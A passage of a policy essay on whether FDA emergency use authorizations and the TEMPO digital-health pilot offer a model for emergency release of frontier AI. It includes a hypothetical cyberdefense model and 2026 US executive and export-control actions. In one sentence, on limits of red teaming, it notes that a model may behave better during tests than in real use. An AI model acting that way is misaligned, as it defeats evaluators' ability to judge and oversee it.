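A company that wants to keep its device on the market usually needs one of three kinds of permission. The most common is 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is the most demanding route. In September 2026, for example, the test maker Aptitude (2026) announced 510(k) clearance for the next generation of its Metrix COVID test.

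If FDA accepts a company's application for review before the declaration ends, the agency doesn't intend to object to continued sales while it decides. A device covered by this policy could therefore stay on the market after its EUA ends without having met the ordinary standard, but only until FDA rules on the application.

FDA gave CLEWICU, one of the four machine-learning products, 510(k) clearance in early 2021, less than a year after its EUA. ELEFT moved to another company, Anumana, and in 2023 FDA cleared Anumana's own electrocardiogram tool for detecting a weak heart. The following year, it cleared a version from Eko that works with Eko's digital stethoscope. The Anumana and Eko products were successors, so their clearances don't show that FDA would have cleared the 2020 version of ELEFT.

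All four EUAs were still in effect in November 2023, according to FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* list, just over three years after COViage received its EUA. The list records legal permission and doesn't show whether any hospital was still using the software. If the EUAs for COViage and the Tiger Tech armband are still in force, they will end on December 26. After that, neither product can stay on sale without ordinary authorization or a pending application that FDA has accepted.

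### Generative AI devices without an EUA

FDA is now letting some generative AI devices reach patients before it has fully reviewed them, through a pilot rather than EUAs. *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a December 2025 FDA notice, describes the program. It covers digital devices, with or without AI, for common chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, persistent muscle or joint pain, and depression. Clinicians must supervise the devices' use, and companies may offer them only through ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for care according to patients' results.

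By August 21, 2026, FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot, including two that use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Limbic is developing a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Cadence's software helps clinicians adjust medication for patients with stage 2 high blood pressure, the more severe of its two usual grades. The other participants are SonderMind, which is making a mental health app, and the glucose monitoring company Dexcom.

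The legal basis is enforcement discretion, in which FDA tells a company it doesn't intend to enforce certain requirements. These can include premarket authorization, the rules for investigational devices, and even FDA's rules on informed consent and ethics review boards. FDA used the same kind of power in March 2020, when it let companies sell antibody tests before the agency had reviewed them. This time it is choosing each participant and asking for much more in return.

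| | EUA | TEMPO pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 564, after an EUA declaration | Enforcement discretion, with no emergency needed |
| Evidence of benefit | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective | Reasonable expectation that the device could benefit patients |
| Risk | Benefits must outweigh risks, which can be serious | No potential for serious risk to patients |
| Scale | No general limit on the number of products | About ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas |
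| Follow-up | Harm reports; FDA may also require effectiveness data | Real-world performance data, interim reports and a planned application for ordinary authorization |
| End | Revocation, or termination of the declaration | No general end date; FDA can narrow or withdraw its discretion |

An EUA gives a product firmer legal footing than TEMPO does. It makes distribution lawful even though the product doesn't meet ordinary requirements, while under TEMPO those requirements still exist and FDA only promises not to act on them. Both decisions are hard to challenge. Section 564 leaves EUAs to the agency's discretion, and in *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case about FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce.

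One important advantage of the pilot's design over the COViage EUA is that FDA expects participants to collect data on how patients fare and then use it to apply for ordinary authorization. It also asks applicants for performance goals, a statistical plan and a timetable, with progress reports perhaps every six months. Medicare will publish results adjusted for patients' risk and can remove organizations that perform badly.

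The safeguards for patients are less settled. The TEMPO notice mentions cautions on labels but has no general rule, like the one for EUAs, that recipients should learn of the product's status and their right to refuse it. However, the law firm Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025) lists disclosure of the pilot and enhanced consent among the safeguards. *Staying on TEMPO*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that FDA has not set the evidence threshold or the duration of its leniency in advance. Limiting risk also depends heavily on clinicians catching mistakes, and a bad recommendation about blood pressure drugs or a bad reply to a severely depressed patient could do serious harm.

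FDA acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for their pilot uses. Real-world data may not show whether they do, because the notice doesn't require a comparison group. People often start treatment when their blood pressure or depression is unusually bad, and many would improve somewhat without treatment. If companies track only their own patients, FDA could have plenty of data but no good way to tell what the product contributed, as happened with the Mayo plasma program.

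The agency is still deciding what to require of such devices outside the pilot. On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterward. The paper had received hundreds of comments by November, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Companies in the pilot are therefore gathering evidence for ordinary authorization before FDA has decided what that evidence should be.

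## Whether the model carries over to frontier AI

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean ordinary approval, in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether this could work for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It never mentions EUA. It cites several licensing proposals, including *Safe Before Sale*, a 2023 paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute that draws lessons for AI from the FDA. *Certified Safe* (2024), another plan for approving frontier models, borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

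Sherkow (2022), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and the Public Health*, analyzes EUAs as a way of regulating new technology in general, and suggests that scholars could use his framework to assess the AI sandboxes then planned in Europe. But neither Sherkow nor Carpenter and Ezell propose emergency authorization for a frontier model, so applying section 564 to one takes some extrapolation.

### The case for an emergency route

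A regulatory sandbox lets firms use a new product under relaxed rules, with supervision and limits on scope and time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed the idea for financial technology in 2015. Sherkow argues that EUAs have the same main features. Companies work out the terms with the regulator, real customers use the product, and the regulator learns from the results. The regulator can also adapt the terms to different versions of a technology and can end the experiment.

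A limited release like this could help with a weakness of AI approval by exposing problems that laboratory tests miss. Drug regulators mostly know what to look for, such as liver damage, and have good methods for measuring it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that no comparable indicators exist for catastrophic risks from AI. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is biased toward failures somebody has already imagined, and a model may behave better during tests than in actual use.

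But a sandbox only produces knowledge if someone collects the results. Sherkow treats continual data reporting as part of the arrangement, yet FDA authorized the hospital software COViage without requiring anyone to compare its predictions with what happened to patients. The PREP Act's immunity also extended to COVID-19 products with EUAs, whereas Sherkow thinks the Act doesn't usually cover EUA products and so expects the threat of lawsuits to keep companies careful. A sandbox for AI would need explicit rules on data and liability.

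The other argument for an emergency route is that delay can do harm. Critics of the FDA have long complained that patients die while the agency waits for data. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval a bad fit for fast-moving AI, and notes that businesses around the world can suffer when a model they rely on disappears. Delay could be especially harmful in cybersecurity, because attackers may already have tools that defenders are still waiting for.

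Cato concludes that the government shouldn't adopt FDA-style approval, not that it should add an emergency exception. But if a government did adopt it, the delay it causes would be a good reason to include an exception from the start. It's less clear how much time an exception would save, since much of the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines had other causes, such as guaranteed government purchases. Frontier AI companies already have plenty of customers, so I expect an exception would mostly let them release finished models sooner, not develop them faster.

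### Lower standards, political pressure and unfinished studies

Sherkow himself gives several reasons for caution. One is that reviewers who get used to a lower standard in an emergency may start applying it elsewhere. His example is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that FDA approved in June 2021 because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. An earlier study had stopped because of poor results, and FDA's advisers had voted overwhelmingly against approval. Two FDA lawyers, Frank Sasinowski and James Valentine, suggested that reviewers had carried the EUA standard over to Aduhelm.

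Sherkow finds this explanation credible but acknowledges that the causes were probably complex. An obvious alternative explanation is that FDA had relied on surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, long before COVID-19. Carpenter and Ezell say that FDA now approves most or all new drugs this way in some areas of medicine. Aduhelm is therefore weak evidence that EUAs lowered standards for ordinary approval.

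Surrogates are still a problem for AI, even without an emergency. A model's score on a hacking test is a stand-in for how much damage it could do in attackers' hands. Regulators have nothing like the decades of data that relate blood sugar to the complications of diabetes, and an emergency would give them even less time to find out how well hacking scores predict real harm.

Political pressure is a more serious concern, because the evidence for it is much better. Sherkow counts at least four COVID-19 products for which the White House put intense pressure on FDA. He thinks an emergency route encourages such pressure, since politicians can use it when the ordinary process proves too strict. He proposes that agencies decide before any emergency what evidence they will require, who will review it and when they may act, and that they then publish the data. FDA's written criteria and public advisory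 meetings helped protect its vaccine decisions. Publishing the data would be harder for a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, because details of what it can do might help attackers. An AI agency could publish its criteria and reasoning but might have to show some of the evidence only to outside reviewers with security clearances.

Companies may also fail to finish the studies they promise to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%. These were ordinary approvals, and FDA should have more leverage over an EUA, which it can revoke more easily. But FDA let many device EUAs continue for years without requiring companies to seek ordinary clearance.

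Slow follow-up would be even less useful for AI. A company may replace a frontier model within months, so a five-year study would mostly be of historical interest. A short, fixed expiry date would work better than a promise of follow-up data. For example, an authorization could lapse after 90 days unless the company had delivered usable data on incidents and benefits.

### A cyberdefense model under the EUA criteria

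Suppose Congress requires six months of testing before any frontier model is released. Three months into one model's tests, attackers start shutting down hospitals and water systems by exploiting flaws in widely used software. The model finds and patches such flaws much faster than anything on the market, and its developer asks to release it early.

Section 564 wouldn't apply because the AI model isn't a medical product, so Congress would have to write an equivalent for AI. Attacks that close emergency rooms can kill people, so they would easily meet any similar requirement that the threat be serious or life-threatening.

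Showing that this model works would also be easier than showing that most drugs do. Testers could run it on copies of the affected software, including some with planted flaws, and see within days whether it finds the flaws and whether its patches work. The "may be effective" standard would be needlessly weak, because the agency could demand much better evidence without losing much time, as FDA did with vaccines.

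Weighing benefits against risks is harder, because attackers could use the same model to find flaws before anyone patches them. The risk depends heavily on how many organizations get access. Suppose each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting attackers get the model, through theft or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with 50 organizations (1 − 0.999^50) and about 63% with 1,000.

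When FDA lets one more hospital use an unproven treatment, the added risk falls mainly on that hospital's patients, but each additional organization with access to the AI model adds a small risk for everyone. Giving access to a few dozen large software vendors could probably provide much of the benefit, since their patches would protect their customers too.

Finally, the agency would have to check for an adequate alternative. If an approved model could find the same flaws with more computing power or more help from human experts, the new one wouldn't qualify. A model that did qualify might stop qualifying within months if the agency approved a competitor's model.

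The developer would have a good case for releasing the model to vetted defenders for a few weeks, with logs of how they use it and prompt reports of any misuse. Its case for a general release would be weak. The EUA criteria work reasonably well in this example, but mainly because the agency can limit who gets the model.

### Where AI differs from medicine

In a pandemic, the virus is the threat and the medical product is supposed to counter it. A useless drug can hurt patients, but it doesn't make the virus more dangerous. With the cyberdefense model, evidence that it works is also evidence that it's dangerous, since the more flaws it can find, the more attackers would want it. AI developers could even contribute to the emergencies that justify their exemptions. If one company's model makes attacks easier, its competitors can argue that defenders urgently need their models, which may then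 make the next wave of attacks worse.

The danger can also begin before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on the shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that regulation start before a company trains a model. An emergency rule about release would not address that earlier risk.

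An AI model can also harm people who never use it. Patients can normally refuse a product under an EUA, and a vaccine's effect on people who don't take it is mostly protective. If attackers obtained the cyberdefense model and used it against a water utility, the utility's customers would have had no chance to refuse. Immunity from lawsuits is therefore harder to defend for AI, because many of the people injured would have had no say in the decision and no direct benefit from it.

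Revocation would work very well for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can cut off every user at once, which is faster than any drug recall. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, modify them and run them on their own computers, and the government can't get them back. An emergency authorization that allowed publication therefore couldn't be reversed in practice. Excluding open weights would have a drawback, since some hospitals and utilities may not want to send sensitive code to an outside company, but the agency could let them run the model on secured machines without publishing the weights.

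The last difference is legal. An EUA lifts a ban on selling unapproved products, and the United States has no such general ban for AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The EUA precedent would therefore become directly useful only if Congress first required approval.

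### What the US government did in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

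The order also told officials to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organizations badly need help, but there are thousands of them and many have weak security, so giving them all direct access to the models would create the same leak problem as in the cyberdefense example. It would be safer to give them patches, which the order's planned clearinghouse for software flaws is supposed to help distribute.

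On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Cato, the controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models, and Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned with new safeguards that limited its abilities.

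OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch by July 8. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the threat of export controls now makes the testing program "voluntary" in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute reaches much the same conclusion.

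They are probably right that companies now feel obliged to cooperate. But the Anthropic case doesn't show that the government punishes companies for refusing tests. Cato itself reports Anthropic's claim that it tested the model with officials, who assured it the model was safe. If that's true, cooperating with the tests did not protect Anthropic, which is a more troubling lesson for companies. Outsiders also had reason to wonder about the administration's motives, because it was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Defense Department designation. Conner accepts, though, that the restrictions may have been legitimate.

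Secrecy makes such doubts hard to resolve. The administration finalized its testing framework in August but didn't publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't even know which models it covered. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks this informal system may be worse, because an agency acting under a statute at least has to give reasons and allow appeals. That is true of ordinary FDA approval but much less true of EUAs, which Congress largely shielded from judicial review.

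Several proposals would strengthen the system. OpenAI has called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), along with independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Mandatory testing amounts to approval only if a bad result can block the release. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In August he described two newly introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

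| Measure | What it does | If the government does nothing | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUA | Permits an unapproved medical product | The product normally stays off the market | In use |
| Executive Order 14409 | Offers voluntary testing before release | The company may release the model | Signed June 2; framework unpublished on October 13 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Restricted who could use the models | The models stay available | Lifted June 30 |
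| Mandatory testing by CAISI | Would require tests before release | Depends on whether release must wait for the results | OpenAI proposal |
| Temporary power to restrict models | Would let the president limit a model | The model stays available | Center for American Progress proposal |

An EUA allows a product to be used, while an emergency power to restrict an AI model would stop its use. Speed matters in both cases, because patients may miss out on a useful product if FDA is slow, and people keep using a dangerous model until the government restricts it. But the two powers need different safeguards. A company that FDA refuses an EUA is no worse off legally than before it asked, whereas a restriction takes away something the company and its customers were lawfully using. The case for court review is therefore stronger for AI restrictions than for EUAs. Congress could let the government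 act first and require it to justify the restriction to a judge within days, using classified evidence if necessary. Copying section 564's limits on court review would instead give the president the kind of unchecked control over AI releases that both Conner and Cato warn about.
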